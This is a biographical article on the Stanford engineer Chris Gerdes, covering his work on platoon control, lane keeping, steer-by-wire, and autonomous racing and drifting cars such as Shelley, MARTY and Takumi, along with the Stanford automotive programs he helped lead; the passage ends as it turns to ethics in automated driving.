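# J. Christian Gerdes: a career in vehicle dynamics and automated-vehicle safety

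## Education, truck engineering and first years at Stanford

J. Christian (Chris) Gerdes is an American mechanical engineer who studies how cars move, especially when their tires are close to sliding, and how computers should drive them. He is professor emeritus of mechanical engineering at Stanford University, where his research group, the Dynamic Design Lab, built self-driving cars that race and drift. He was also the first chief innovation officer of the US Department of Transportation, from February 2016 to January 2017, according to Computer History Museum's *Chris Gerdes*. He now works at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, as Field Safety Architect, according to FAV Summit's *Chris Gerdes*.

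### Automated highways

Gerdes earned two bachelor's degrees from the University of Pennsylvania in 1990, one in mechanical engineering and applied mechanics and one in economics, with a concentration in entrepreneurial management. He earned a master's in mechanical engineering there in 1992 and a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1996, according to his Stanford University faculty profile. His entry in Academic Tree, a genealogy of researchers and their teachers, lists J. Karl Hedrick as his doctoral adviser.

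Hedrick had moved his Vehicle Dynamics Laboratory from MIT to Berkeley in 1988. Alleyne, Hedrick and Tomizuka recount in a memorial tribute that he extended his work there from single vehicles to groups. One of his subjects was the platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together with linked braking and acceleration. A platoon needs string stability, meaning that an error in one gap shrinks as it passes back along the line. If each car amplified the error by a tenth, it would nearly double over seven cars.

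Gerdes's dissertation dealt with the lower of two controllers in an automated platoon. The upper controller calculates the acceleration each car needs to hold its gap, and the lower controller has to produce that acceleration with the throttle and brakes. Neither responds instantly or in simple proportion to the command. Engine torque takes time to build, and brake pressure has to pass through a booster and hydraulic lines. The throttle and brakes also have opposite effects, so the controller must choose between them.

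A natural point for switching between throttle and brakes is the deceleration the car would have with the throttle closed, from drag and engine braking alone. The throttle is enough unless the upper controller commands a stronger deceleration, which requires the brakes. Near the switching point, small measurement errors would make the controller switch back and forth. Hysteresis prevents this by requiring the command to pass that point by some margin before the controller switches. Gerdes and Hedrick published a paper on hysteresis in brake and throttle switching in 1999.

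The dissertation's title begins *Decoupled Design of Robust Controllers for Nonlinear Systems*, and the decoupling addresses a more general difficulty. An outer loop sets a target torque, and an inner loop adjusts the throttle or brake pressure to reach it. To follow a moving target well, the inner loop needs the target's rate of change. Getting that rate by differentiating the outer loop's equations produces expressions that grow with every added layer. In dynamic surface control, a method that Swaroop, Hedrick, Yip and Gerdes set out in a 2000 journal article, the designer passes the target x through a simple filter first:

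τ·(dz/dt) + z = x

Here z is the smoothed target and τ is a short time constant. The rate of change is then (x − z)/τ, which takes only a subtraction and a division to compute. The smoothing adds a small lag, which the designer has to show is harmless.

In August 1997, a year after Gerdes finished, an eight-car platoon using this division into upper and lower controllers carried visitors for several weeks in a public demonstration in San Diego.

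### From trucks to Stanford

Gerdes was a senior research engineer at Daimler-Benz Research and Technology North America from 1996 to 1998, according to Dynamic Design Lab's *J. Christian Gerdes*. SVOD's biographical note, *Chris Gerdes*, adds that he was project leader for vehicle dynamics at the company's Vehicle Systems Technology Center, where he worked on safety analysis and simulation-based design of heavy trucks for Freightliner. He continued to study trucks, and between 2000 and 2003 he and Hong Bae published several papers on heavy vehicles in automated highway systems, including ways to modify the commands sent to the vehicles.

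Gerdes joined Stanford in 1998 with a Frederick Emmons Terman Fellowship, which he held until 2001. Much of his group's early work concerned the friction limit and sideslip.

### Why cars slide

Apart from air resistance and gravity, every force that changes a car's motion passes through four patches of rubber, each about the size of a hand. A tire produces sideways force by rolling in a slightly different direction from the one it points in. The force grows in proportion to the angle between the two directions when that angle is small, then levels off until more steering adds no grip. The largest force available before the tire slides is called the friction limit, or the limit of handling, and is about the friction coefficient μ times the load on the tire.

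For a car on a flat bend this gives a top speed. Holding a car of mass m on a circle of radius R at speed v takes a sideways force of mv²/R, and the tires can supply at most μmg, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The mass cancels, which leaves

v = √(μgR)

On a bend with a radius of 50 m and a friction coefficient of 0.9, typical of dry asphalt, the maximum cornering speed is about 21 m/s, or 76 km/h. With a coefficient of 0.3, as on packed snow, it is about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. A driver who usually takes the bend at 60 km/h is well below the limit on dry asphalt but would exceed it on packed snow.

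Braking uses the same grip as cornering. A car that takes the dry bend at 70 km/h already uses 7.6 of the 8.8 m/s² its tires can provide. Because the two forces act at right angles, they combine like the sides of a right triangle, which leaves about 4.6 m/s² for braking, roughly half of what the car could manage in a straight line.

When a car reaches the limit of its tires' grip, it runs wide if the front tires slide first, but if the rear tires do, the tail swings out and the car may spin. Sideslip, the angle between the direction a car points and the direction it travels, shows when the tail is starting to swing out. In normal driving, it is a few degrees at most.

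### Measuring sideslip

A stability controller would work better with a measurement of the sideslip angle, but ordinary cars have no sensor for it. They have a gyroscope that measures the rate of turn and an accelerometer that measures sideways acceleration. Adding up the acceleration over time gives a sideways speed, but the errors add up too. On a road banked by 3 degrees, gravity alone produces a reading of about 0.5 m/s², so after ten seconds a car that was not sliding would appear to be moving sideways at 5 m/s.

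Gerdes and David Bevly used GPS to estimate a car's sideslip, the difference between the direction it points and the direction it travels. A GPS receiver measures velocity as well as position, and the velocity gives the direction of travel. Adding up the gyroscope's readings over time gives the direction the car points. Inertial sensors are faster than GPS, but they drift and GPS does not, so an estimator relies on them between satellite readings and corrects their drift whenever a new reading arrives. In January 2004, Bevly and Gerdes received a US patent on using GPS to determine and control sideslip. Bevly was a collaborator rather than Gerdes's doctoral student. Stanford University's GPS laboratory gives Parkinson as his adviser in its *Alumni* list, and the three men also wrote together about steering farm tractors at high speed.

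Banked roads remained a problem because an accelerometer can give the same reading when a car leans outward in a corner as when it is on a tilted road. In 2004, Ryu and Gerdes separated the two in *Estimation of Vehicle Roll and Road Bank Angle*, using a model that treats roll as part of the vehicle's motion and the bank as an outside disturbance. The model predicts how much the body should roll, and the estimator attributes whatever the model cannot account for to the road.

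### A spring to the center of the lane

The group's best-known early project was a lane-keeping assistant. US road crashes killed more than 40,000 people a year at the time, and a third of fatal crashes involved a car that left its lane and hit a stationary object, according to Stanford Magazine's *The Brains Behind the Wheel* (2005).

Gerdes and Eric Rossetter borrowed the idea of an artificial potential field, the subject of Rossetter's 2003 thesis, which appears in Dynamic Design Lab's *Driver Assistance and Augmentation Systems*. The designer assigns a hazard value to every position on the road, lowest in the middle of the lane and rising toward the edges. The computer then steers as if the car were a marble in a valley, a comparison made in a talk abstract from the GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. The driver feels nothing in the center of the lane, but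 when the car drifts away, it steers gently back toward it.

The imaginary spring makes it possible to prove limits on how far the car strays. In a simplified model where the car moves only sideways, the hazard is ½ky² and the added force is −ky, where y is the offset from the lane center and k is the spring's stiffness. The sum of the car's sideways kinetic energy and the spring's energy cannot grow unless something outside adds to it. Without such a disturbance, a car of mass m that crosses the center at sideways speed u never strays further than u√(m/k). For a 1,500 kg car drifting at 0.5 m/s against a spring of 1,500 newtons per meter, that limit is 0.5 m, which is less than the 0.9 m a 1.8 m wide car has to spare on each side of a 3.6 m lane. Mathematicians call an energy-like quantity used this way a Lyapunov function, and the group used more elaborate ones to cover curves and other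 disturbances.

Other traffic was harder to handle because a moving hazard cannot be represented as a fixed valley. *Combining Lanekeeping and Vehicle Following with Hazard Maps*, by Gerdes, Rossetter and Saur, addressed the case of a car ahead. Their framework requires every control force to be either the slope of a hazard or a kind of artificial damping, and they worked out how to express vehicle following in those terms.

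The test car was a 1997 Corvette. The group had replaced its steering column with motors that turned the wheels, and the car located its lane using three GPS antennas and a detailed digital map. A reporter for Stanford Magazine drove it at under 10 mph around a course of traffic cones on the roof of a Stanford parking structure. When the reporter let go of the wheel, the car followed the curve. A driver could override the assistant by steering firmly, and Gerdes told the magazine that it would "let you steer right off a cliff" if that was the driver's choice. He expected a commercial version to need cameras as well as GPS, because tall buildings can deflect satellite signals.

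Joshua Switkes, a graduate student in the lab who later co-founded the truck-platooning company Peloton Technology with Gerdes, studied what the driver should feel through the steering wheel when a lanekeeping system is active. A tug on the wheel lets the driver feel what the system is doing. But if the driver's grip is loose, the tug also turns the wheel, which acts as a steering command, so the correction is applied twice. In *Handwheel Force Feedback for Lanekeeping Assistance* (2006), Switkes, Rossetter, Coe and Gerdes warned that a badly designed combination of force feedback and lanekeeping assistance can destabilize the car, and they checked their analysis with experiments.

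Gerdes did not see lane keeping as a step toward driverless cars. In 2005 he thought computers could not take in everything that happens on a highway, and that people were very good at reacting to changing conditions. He said it was "more realistic to work on the things that people don't do well."

### Steering by wire

The Corvette used steer-by-wire, in which electronics instead of a mechanical link connect the steering wheel to the road wheels. A computer can therefore turn the road wheels by a different angle from the one the driver asks for. Yih (2005) used this in *Steer-by-Wire*, a thesis from the lab, to change how a car handles without modifying its hardware.

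The method takes only a line or two of algebra. In ordinary driving the sideways force on the front tires is proportional to their slip angle, which is β + ar/v − δ, where β is the sideslip, r the rate of turn, a the distance from the center of mass to the front axle and δ the angle of the front wheels. Suppose the driver asks for the angle d and the computer instead applies

δ = (1 + η)d − η(β + ar/v)

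Substituting this in gives a slip angle of (1 + η)(β + ar/v − d). The car then behaves as if its front tires were stiffer by a factor of 1 + η, or softer if η is negative, so a driver could choose sharper or calmer handling. The method depends on a good measurement of sideslip, and it cannot raise the friction limit because the real tires still have to produce the force.

Yih also used the steering motors as sensors. The sideways force on a tire acts slightly behind the axis on which the wheel steers, so it twists the wheel back toward straight ahead. Yih used a model to predict this twist and canceled it with a feedforward command, which left smaller errors for feedback to correct. Because a motor's current indicates its torque, Yih could also use the current to estimate the tire force, and from that the sideslip. These estimates agreed well with those from GPS and inertial sensors.

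Judy Hsu, whose principal advisor was Gerdes, took this further in her dissertation, *Estimation and Control of Lateral Tire Forces Using Steering Torque* (2009). As a tire nears its limit, the point where the force acts moves forward, and the twist on the wheel begins to fall while the force is still rising. Steering torque can therefore be used to detect the friction limit before the car reaches it, unlike GPS, which measures only what the car has already done.

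A car without a steering column depends on its electronics for safety. The group's second by-wire car, an electric vehicle called P1, could steer its left and right wheels independently, and the researchers experimented with stopping it by turning both rear wheels inward, the way a skier stops with a snowplow. Christopher Gadda, Shad Laws and Gerdes worked on detecting faults by comparing the car's measured behavior with a model's prediction. Gerdes expected drivers to find it hard at first to give up a mechanical connection they trusted.

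### Engines and awards

Gerdes also studied homogeneous charge compression ignition (HCCI). An HCCI engine mixes fuel and air beforehand, as a gasoline engine does, and compresses the mixture until it ignites by itself, as in a diesel. It can be efficient and produce little nitrogen oxide. But the timing of ignition depends on the temperature and makeup of the mixture, because the engine has no spark or late fuel injection to set it.

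One way to influence both is to keep some hot exhaust in the cylinder by changing when the valves open and close. The exhaust from each combustion then helps heat the next charge, so each cycle affects the one after it. Gregory Shaver, Gerdes and several colleagues wrote simple physical models of this link and used them to choose the valve timing. By 2004 they were publishing on controlling ignition timing, peak pressure and work output together. The approach is similar to Gerdes's work on tires in that it uses a model small enough to run in real time in place of something the engineer cannot measure or command directly.

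Stanford University dates Gerdes's CAREER award from the National Science Foundation and his Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers to 2002. He also received a best paper award at a symposium on advanced vehicle control that year. He received the Institute of Navigation's Samuel M. Burka Award in 2004 and the Ralph R. Teetor Educational Award from SAE International, the vehicle engineers' society, in 2005. In 2006 he received SAE's Arch T. Colwell Merit Award and the Rudolf Kalman Award from the control division of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

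### Lane keeping beyond the limit

By 2008 the group had combined its work on lane keeping and tires. Engineers usually designed lane-keeping systems assuming that tire force stays proportional to slip angle, and left stability control to handle the region where the force levels off. A car that leaves its lane on ice needs help in that region. In *Lanekeeping at the Limits of Handling*, Talvala and Gerdes used a tire model that covers the whole force curve, including the part past the peak, and looked for a single Lyapunov function that would prove the car stable at every point on it. According to the GRASP Lab abstract, the lane-keeping guarantees also held in experiments with the Corvette and P1 beyond the friction limit. Repeated testing beyond that limit required a closed track, and the group soon took its research to one with self-driving race cars.

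## Self-driving race and drift cars at the Dynamic Design Lab

The Dynamic Design Lab took up racing to study emergencies. Gerdes wants cars that can "avoid any accident that can be avoided within the laws of physics," as he told Nash (2017) in *High-Performance Autonomous Vehicles with Chris Gerdes*. A car traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on dry asphalt needs about 51 m to stop once its brakes take hold. Moving 2 m to the side and straightening out takes only about 29 m if the tires use all their grip, or about 40 m using half their grip. If an obstacle appears 30 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time, and it can swerve clear only by using about nine-tenths of its grip.

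Electronic stability control in ordinary cars brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power to keep the car stable. Gerdes argued in Stanford News' *Introducing MARTY, Stanford's self-driving, electric, drifting DeLorean* (2015) that a car sometimes has to give up stability, as rally drivers do, to turn sharply enough to avoid a crash. He said in Hagerty's *Stanford and Toyota are sending AI to drifting school* that racing drivers routinely use all the available friction and that the lab has modeled its algorithms on them since 2008.

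### Shelley

The lab's first self-driving race car was Shelley, an Audi TTS. Volkswagen's Electronics Research Lab converted it to drive by wire and designed its safety systems, while Gerdes's group wrote the control algorithms, according to a press release in Autoblog's *Audi drops more photos and info on Shelley the autonomous TT* (2009). The group named the car after Michèle Mouton, a former Audi rally driver.

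The first goal was Pikes Peak, a Colorado mountain with a well-known hill-climb race. Shelley's only remote control was a kill switch, according to *Stanford's robotic Audi to brave Pikes Peak without a driver* (2010). In September 2010 the car drove the 12.42-mile course to the 14,110-foot summit without stopping and with nobody at the wheel, Auto123 reported, citing an Audi announcement. The software company Oracle was a project partner. Gerdes said in Audi's release that the aim was to learn how the best drivers control a car and use that knowledge to assist both the robot and ordinary drivers.

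Shelley then moved to Thunderhill Raceway in Northern California. By August 2012 it was lapping the 3-mile course in under two and a half minutes and exceeding 120 mph on the straights, according to *Shelley, Stanford's robotic racecar, hits the track* (Carey, 2012). It later beat David Vodden, an amateur touring-class champion, by 0.4 seconds, Truckers News reported in *Autonomous car outraces champion driver*. That margin, about 0.3 percent of a lap, shows only that the two were closely matched. Gerdes was more interested in the parts of the course that Shelley took at 50 to 75 mph, which he said are closer to the speeds of most collisions (Stanford News, *Stanford engineers test autonomous car algorithms in quest for safer driving*).

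### How Shelley follows a racing line

The computer needs a path and a speed for every point on it, and each depends on the other. Kapania, Subosits and Gerdes (2019), in *A Sequential Two-Step Algorithm for Fast Generation of Vehicle Racing Trajectories*, solved for them in turn. They start with any path around the track and find the fastest speed that friction allows. On a bend of radius R the cornering limit is √(μgR), as before, but the car also has to be able to reach that speed and to slow down from it. The algorithm works forward along the path to find how fast the car can accelerate out of each bend, then backward to find where it must start braking for the next. The grip left for braking or accelerating at any point is

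a = √((μg)² − (v²/R)²)

and the final speed is the lowest that any of these limits gives. A car that approaches a dry 50 m bend, with its limit of 21 m/s, on a straight at 50 m/s has to start braking about 117 m before the bend.

The second step keeps the speeds fixed and makes the path as straight as the track's edges allow. A wider arc allows a higher speed, which is why racing drivers enter a bend from the outside, cut close to the inside and run wide at the exit. This step is a convex optimization, a problem in which any solution that is better than those near it is also the best overall. The algorithm repeats both steps until the predicted lap time stops improving. When Shelley drove the resulting path, its line and lap time were comparable to a professional driver's.

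The car then has to steer along the path. In *Controlling an Autonomous Racing Vehicle*, the group combined feedforward, computed in advance from a model of the car, with feedback that corrects measured errors. For a car with wheelbase L on a bend of radius R, the feedforward steering angle is

δ = L/R + α_f − α_r

where α_f and α_r are the slip angles that the front and rear tires need to produce the cornering force. With a wheelbase of 2.5 m and a radius of 50 m, the first term is 2.9 degrees. If the front tires need 6 degrees of slip and the rear tires 5, the driver or computer has to add another degree.

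No model is exact, so feedback adds a correction proportional to

e + x·Δψ

Here e is the car's sideways distance from the path, Δψ is the error in its heading and x is a distance ahead of the car. The sum is roughly how far off the path the car would be after another x meters on its present heading. The correction works like an imaginary spring attached to a point in front of the car, as in the lab's lane-keeping assistant.

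Near the friction limit this leaves a steady error, because a cornering car does not point exactly where it is going. Kapania and Gerdes (2014) found that feeding the measured sideslip back into the steering made the car follow the path accurately but left it close to instability. They instead predicted the sideslip from the model and used the prediction in the feedforward steering, which kept the accuracy and made the controller robust. They tested it with Shelley on 1.3 km of race track.

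All of this depends on knowing the friction coefficient, μ. If the computer overestimates μ by 4 percent, it enters a bend about 2 percent too fast, and the front tires have no grip left for a correction. Laurense, Goh and Gerdes (2017) based another approach on data from a professional driver. Their controller holds the front tires at the slip angle that gives the most force and stays on the path by changing speed, slowing down to tighten the turn and speeding up to widen it. The car followed a circle at the friction limit without being given a friction value.

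Several students used Shelley for their own research. Nitin Kapania worked on controllers that improve from lap to lap, John Kegelman on turning drivers' skills into algorithms, and Joseph Funke on emergency lane changes. During these years, Gerdes received a second Rudolf Kalman Award (2013) and a second best paper award from the International Symposium on Advanced Vehicle Control (2014), according to Stanford University.

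### X1 and the return of the wheel to the driver

Students built X1, another of the lab's cars, from scratch. It is electric and has steer-by-wire, which the lab also used to study what happens when an automated car returns control to a person.

Holly Russell, then a graduate student in the lab, led an experiment with 22 drivers in a steer-by-wire car developed at Stanford (Kubota, 2016). Each person drove a 15-second course with a straight and a lane change, then let go of the wheel while the car drove itself back to the start. After four normal runs, the researchers changed the steering for ten runs and then restored it for six. For some drivers they changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so that a 30-degree turn of the steering wheel turned the road wheels by 15 degrees instead of 2. This imitated the more sensitive steering drivers feel at higher speed.

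The researchers warned the drivers of the change in steering ratio and let them try it on the straight. The drivers still steered significantly differently from their earlier runs, and they wobbled the wheel as they corrected too much or too little. When the normal ratio came back, they turned the wheel too little at first. They needed no period of adjustment when the steering torque changed. Psychologists have also found that knowing about a change in how a cursor responds to a hand control is not enough to retrain the movement.

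None of the drivers missed the turn, and a jump from 15:1 to 2:1 is larger than most changes in speed would produce. Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019), in *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*, put the adjustment period in Russell's experiment at one to two minutes. They tested whether drivers could adjust by watching the road while the car drove itself. In a simulator, 20 people took over on a bend after about ten seconds of automated driving. The researchers made the ground appear to move 50 percent faster or slower than it should. This biased people's steering when it happened while they were driving, but had no reliable effect when it happened only during the automated driving. Drivers therefore seem to adjust less well by watching than by steering, although the people in this study may have readjusted very quickly after taking over.

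### MARTY and the control of a drift

In October 2015 the lab unveiled MARTY, a 1981 DeLorean fitted with the electric drivetrain of a sports car from Renovo Motors, a Silicon Valley startup. Bridgestone supplied tires. Jonathan Goh, a graduate student, led the project and had already programmed the car to hold a circular doughnut at a large drift angle. Gerdes hoped it would eventually drift beside a car driven by a professional, because drift competitions require precise control while responding to another driver.

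Drifting means cornering at large sideslip with the rear tires sliding. In normal cornering, if the tail moves outward a little, the rear tires' slip angle grows, and so does the force pushing the tail back. Tires that are already sliding produce no extra force, so a small deviation keeps growing. The controller has to balance the car continuously, the way a person balances a broomstick on a palm.

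The controls also have different effects in a drift. At the friction limit, the rear tires produce a total force of fixed size, and the throttle can only change its direction. If that limit is 7,200 N and 4,000 N drives the car forward, about 6,000 N is left to hold the tail sideways. If the driving force rises to 5,000 N, the sideways force falls to about 5,200 N and the car rotates more. "Your steering wheel controls the speed, the throttle affects the rotation," Goh explained in Stanford News' *Driving sideways to move forward* (2019). A controller that uses steering for direction and the throttle for speed would therefore fail, so a drift controller has to calculate the two together.

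By October 2018, MARTY could repeatedly drift through a figure eight at 50 km/h, according to the Stanford Dynamic Design Lab's *News and Media*. It swung from 40 degrees of sideslip on one side to 40 degrees on the other in about a second. In 2019 the lab reported that MARTY had completed a harder test, a kilometer-long obstacle course at Thunderhill, on its first attempt without touching a cone. The computer planned the route in seconds from GPS coordinates. Fredric Aasbo, the 2015 Formula Drift champion, praised the speed and precision of the car's changes of direction.

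With only steering and throttle, an engineer can choose a drifting car's path and sideslip angle, but those determine its speed. Tushar Goel, Goh and Gerdes added the brakes as a third control in a 2020 paper. Lenzo (2024), in *Autonomous Drifting Using Torque Vectoring*, instead used MARTY's separate rear motors to give each rear wheel a different torque. In tests, the car followed steady drifts very well and also followed some more demanding paths.

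### Niki and the neural network

The controllers described so far use physics models, which have to be tuned to a particular surface. In *Neural Network Vehicle Models for High-Performance Automated Driving* (2019), Spielberg, Brown and colleagues tried replacing the physics model with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from data. The network's input was a short history of the car's motion and controls. A car turns less on snow than on asphalt for the same steering, so this history contains information about friction even though no sensor measures it.

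The researchers first trained the network on 200,000 trajectories generated from physics, then on recordings from Thunderhill and from an icy test track near the Arctic Circle, according to Stanford News' *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* (2019). In the first of two track comparisons, Shelley, using the physics-based controller, and a skilled amateur driver each completed ten consecutive trials, with comparable lap times. The repeated trials make this better evidence than the single win over Vodden.

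The second comparison used Niki, a self-driving Volkswagen GTI, on an oval. Niki drove at about 46 mph on the straights and 25 mph in the curves, according to Popular Science's *Before self-driving cars can get safer, they need to push their limits*. The feedforward and feedback structure stayed the same, and only the model changed. Niki followed the path slightly better with the network than with the physics model.

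A network trained on both dry-road and snow data predicted the car's motion appropriately on each surface, without an estimate of the friction. The physics model had to use one average set of values for both surfaces and did worst on the combined data. This test covered only prediction, and the researchers compared controllers directly across surfaces in simulation. The network also did poorly in conditions unlike those in its training data.

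Spielberg, Matthew Brown and Gerdes next used the network in model predictive control. Such a controller predicts where different sequences of commands would take the car over the next stretch of road. Among the sequences that satisfy every constraint, such as staying on the road, it chooses the one with the lowest penalty for things like straying from the path. The car carries out the first command, and the controller repeats the calculation. Spielberg (2022) reported in *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry* that the network did about as well as the physics model on high-friction surfaces and better on low-friction ones, and that it kept a car racing on ice within 20 cm of its path. By then Spielberg was a senior engineer at Motional, a self-driving car company.

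### Takumi and the tandem drift

Takumi is a 2019 Toyota Supra that the lab uses for drifting. On July 23, 2024, Toyota Research Institute (2024) and Stanford announced that Takumi had drifted in tandem with Keisuke, a similar Supra at the institute, while computers drove both cars. Keisuke led, using the institute's algorithms, and Takumi chased it, using Stanford's. Each car solved its own model predictive control problem up to 50 times a second. Keisuke had to sustain a drift along a chosen path, and Takumi had to drift alongside without colliding.

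The cars came within 10 inches of each other at speeds of up to 35 mph, according to Stanford Engineering's *AI-directed, driverless drift*. The teams completed about 12 to 15 successful tests, with a person aboard each car, according to Wolverton's *Tandem Drifting on Autopilot*. Two people on the Toyota side had worked with Gerdes at Stanford. Avinash Balachandran, who had studied steering feel with him, was the institute's vice president for human interactive driving, and John Subosits, a co-author of the racing-line algorithm, worked on the tests.

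The same year, Broadbent, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting*, measured what a learned tire model added. When a drifting car brakes with its front wheels, the front tires are hard to model because they are not always sliding and their contact with the road changes with the steering angle. Goh, Balachandran and others had already shown the value of learned models in *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models* (2023), but without front braking. Broadbent's Stanford team trained a small network on about 30 minutes of drifting, used it to predict the front tires' sideways force, and left the rest of the controller unchanged.

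Takumi then drifted around a circle of 15 m radius at 40 degrees of sideslip. The target speed fell on each of three laps, which required more front braking. Once the drift was steady, the network reduced the average error by 41 percent for speed, 46 percent for sideslip and 55 percent for distance from the path. While the car was entering the drift, however, the network's errors were larger than the physics model's, by 49 percent for speed and 31 percent for sideslip. Less than 5 percent of the training data came from that phase. Delays in estimating the tire forces may also have contributed, since the car's motion changes fastest during entry.

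With the physics model, Takumi gradually slid outward as its tires heated and lost grip. In another 2024 paper, Kobayashi, Weber and Gerdes included tire temperature when planning a drift.

The two teams have since tried the drifting software on ice. Gerdes told Wolverton that in those tests the software found maneuvers that increased safety and that production hardware could perform. In June 2025 the Dynamic Design Lab published *Human-Inspired Autonomous Racing in Low Friction Environments*, which applies the lab's study of human drivers to racing on slippery surfaces.

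### From the track to traffic

A closed track removes much of what makes ordinary driving hard. Niki followed a path and speed set by its engineers and located itself by GPS, instead of using cameras and lidar (laser ranging) to sense its surroundings. Takumi and Keisuke sent each other their planned trajectories over Wi-Fi, which pedestrians and most other drivers do not do. Racing can also test perception. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) notes that landmarks are hard to find at high speed on a monotonous track, but also that a track is less cluttered than a city street and that most self-driving race cars carry precise positioning sensors.

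The same objection came up in February 2022, when Sony AI reported that its neural network GT Sophy had beaten leading players of the video game Gran Turismo. Gerdes wrote a commentary for *Nature*, "Neural networks overtake humans in a racing game." He told Scientific American that the game faithfully represented many of the differences between cars and tracks. Steven Shladover, a research engineer at Berkeley, replied that real roads have cyclists, pedestrians, bad weather and fallen cargo, which the game lacks. Gerdes accepted that developers could not simply transfer the result to a real car, but he told Valentine (2022) that it was "an eye opener for people who develop autonomous vehicles" and a reason to keep an open mind about neural networks.

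Gerdes makes a limited case for the track work. A car that detects a hazard late or hits a patch of ice still has to use its tires well in the second or two that remain. Better control cannot help with a pedestrian the car never detects, and none of these experiments measured how many real crashes it would prevent. To address these limits, the lab has had people drive a real car while wearing virtual-reality headsets that show simulated traffic and pedestrians.

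Gerdes said in Tech Briefs' *Building a Safer AV* that the track work leads to a question of law and ethics as well as engineering. Engineers who can make a car move exactly as they want still have to decide how it should move when a crash may be unavoidable.

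## CARS, the Revs Program and research on ethics and traffic law

Gerdes pursued that question alongside his engineering, partly through the Center for Automotive Research at Stanford (CARS), a partnership between the university and industry that began on October 1, 2008. *Stanford's Automotive Affiliates Program* (CARS, 2012) lists the center's founding directors as Gerdes, the communication professor Clifford Nass and the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun. Sven Beiker oversaw its operations as executive director.

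### CARS and the Volkswagen lab

In March 2010 CARS moved into the Volkswagen Automotive Innovation Lab, an 8,000-square-foot campus building with seven car bays. Volkswagen contributed $2 million to its construction and promised the university's new automotive research center $750,000 a year for five years, according to a company press release in Autoblog (2009). Autoblog's own summary gives the same yearly sum for only three years.

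By August 2012, CARS had 17 corporate members from the United States, Asia and Europe, each paying $32,000 a year, or about $544,000 in total. The fees covered staff, events and the building. Members got workshops, student résumés and introductions to researchers, and CARS encouraged them to arrange research projects directly with individual labs.

CARS also studied the law of automated driving with Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). The two centers planned to define the field, report to Congress and organize a conference. According to an essay published by CIS, Bryant Walker Smith, a fellow at the law school, argued that automated cars were probably already legal in the United States because the law permits whatever it does not prohibit.

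Gerdes's title at CARS varied. Newman (2014), in *How to Make Driverless Cars Behave*, called him program director, and The Stanford Daily's *Self-driving cars that drive like real drivers* (2015) called him director. In January 2023 he was co-director and already professor emeritus, according to *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

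A notice on the Center for Automotive Research at Stanford's *Galleries* page announces that CARS is becoming the Sustainable Mobility Center, which covers transport by land, sea and air. Marco Pavone, an aeronautics professor who previously directed CARS, leads the new center with Ram Rajagopal, a civil engineer, according to Stanford University's *Sustainable Mobility Center aims to transform how the world moves*. Companies still pay membership fees, which now help fund research projects chosen by the faculty directors.

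### The Revs Program

In April 2011 Gerdes, Nass and Michael Shanks, a classics professor, launched the Revs Program at Stanford to study the car's history and place in society. Miles Collier, a Florida philanthropist with more than 100 classic cars, wanted a university to put his collection to intellectual use. He considered Northwestern, MIT and Carnegie Mellon before choosing Stanford, and he gave several million dollars to start the program, according to The Stanford Daily. Nass was the director at the launch. Racer's *Horsepower meets brainpower at the Rolex Monterey Motorsports Reunion* (August 2014) identifies Gerdes as director, while Shanks writes in *Revs Program at Stanford* that he directed the program with Nass and Gerdes.

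One Revs class restored a 1962 Cadillac, and another project examined how the stock-car driver Dale Earnhardt Sr. built his following. The program and Stanford Libraries created an online library of automotive publications and images. From 2013 to 2016, the program awarded a prize to the most historically significant car at the Pebble Beach Concours d'Elegance, an annual gathering of collectors.

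Gerdes saw the collection as a chance to put sensors on old cars and learn how they performed and why their designers made the choices they did. He would instrument the car, and Nass would instrument the driver. At a Porsche event at the Laguna Seca track in California in 2011, they wired up the head and torso of John Morton, a former professional racer, in a Porsche-Abarth from Collier's collection. *Stanford/REVS Receives Road & Track Archives* (Lynch, 2013) includes a photograph of this. In 2012 the program recorded the body temperature, heart rate and brain activity of two drivers who raced a 1966 Ford GT40, according to CarAdvice's *Ford GT40 racing drivers give autonomous cars driving lessons*.

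The researchers hoped to learn which parts of a lap demand conscious effort. In a 2012 talk, *The future race car*, Gerdes explained that a resting brain tends to produce alpha waves, while theta waves accompany mental work such as processing what the eyes see. Scalp electrodes pick up only general electrical activity, however. Gerdes told The Stanford Daily in 2015 that his team could see patterns at different points on the track but could not tell whether the driver was concentrating on a turn, planning to pass someone or thinking about dinner.

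After Nass died, Gerdes's lab continued the project with colleagues from the medical school. Some of the later studies used simpler tasks, which made the signals easier to interpret. In a 2017 study, 23 adults steered through a navigation task while the researchers reversed the controls or sped up the moving object. Both changes increased activity in the same region toward the back of the brain, and more activity there was associated with better performance, according to an abstract in Gerdes's Stanford University profile. The result concerns hand-eye coordination in general rather than racing specifically.

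The recordings from the cars were easier to use. *Insights into vehicle trajectories at the handling limits* (Kegelman, Harbott and Gerdes, 2017) described a database of measurements from vintage cars at live races. The researchers intended to make it public because racing teams release little data, and they used it to measure how consistently professional drivers repeat their performance. Shelley, the lab's self-driving Audi, followed one planned path as closely as it could, but Gerdes told The Stanford Daily that human drivers readily adjust theirs when they see an opportunity or feel a small change in the car.

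### Duties as constraints, aims as costs

Drivers on ordinary roads also depart from the plan, sometimes by breaking a traffic law. From 2012 to 2014, Gerdes worked on how to program such choices under a Villa Ladenburg Fellowship from the Daimler and Benz Foundation, which was funding a project on how driverless cars would change society. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who led the project's work on ethics, spent a sabbatical with CARS. "Engineers and philosophers can talk to each other much better than we ever expected," Gerdes said, according to WardsAuto's *Autonomous Cars Will Need Ethics, Morals and NASCAR Mode*.

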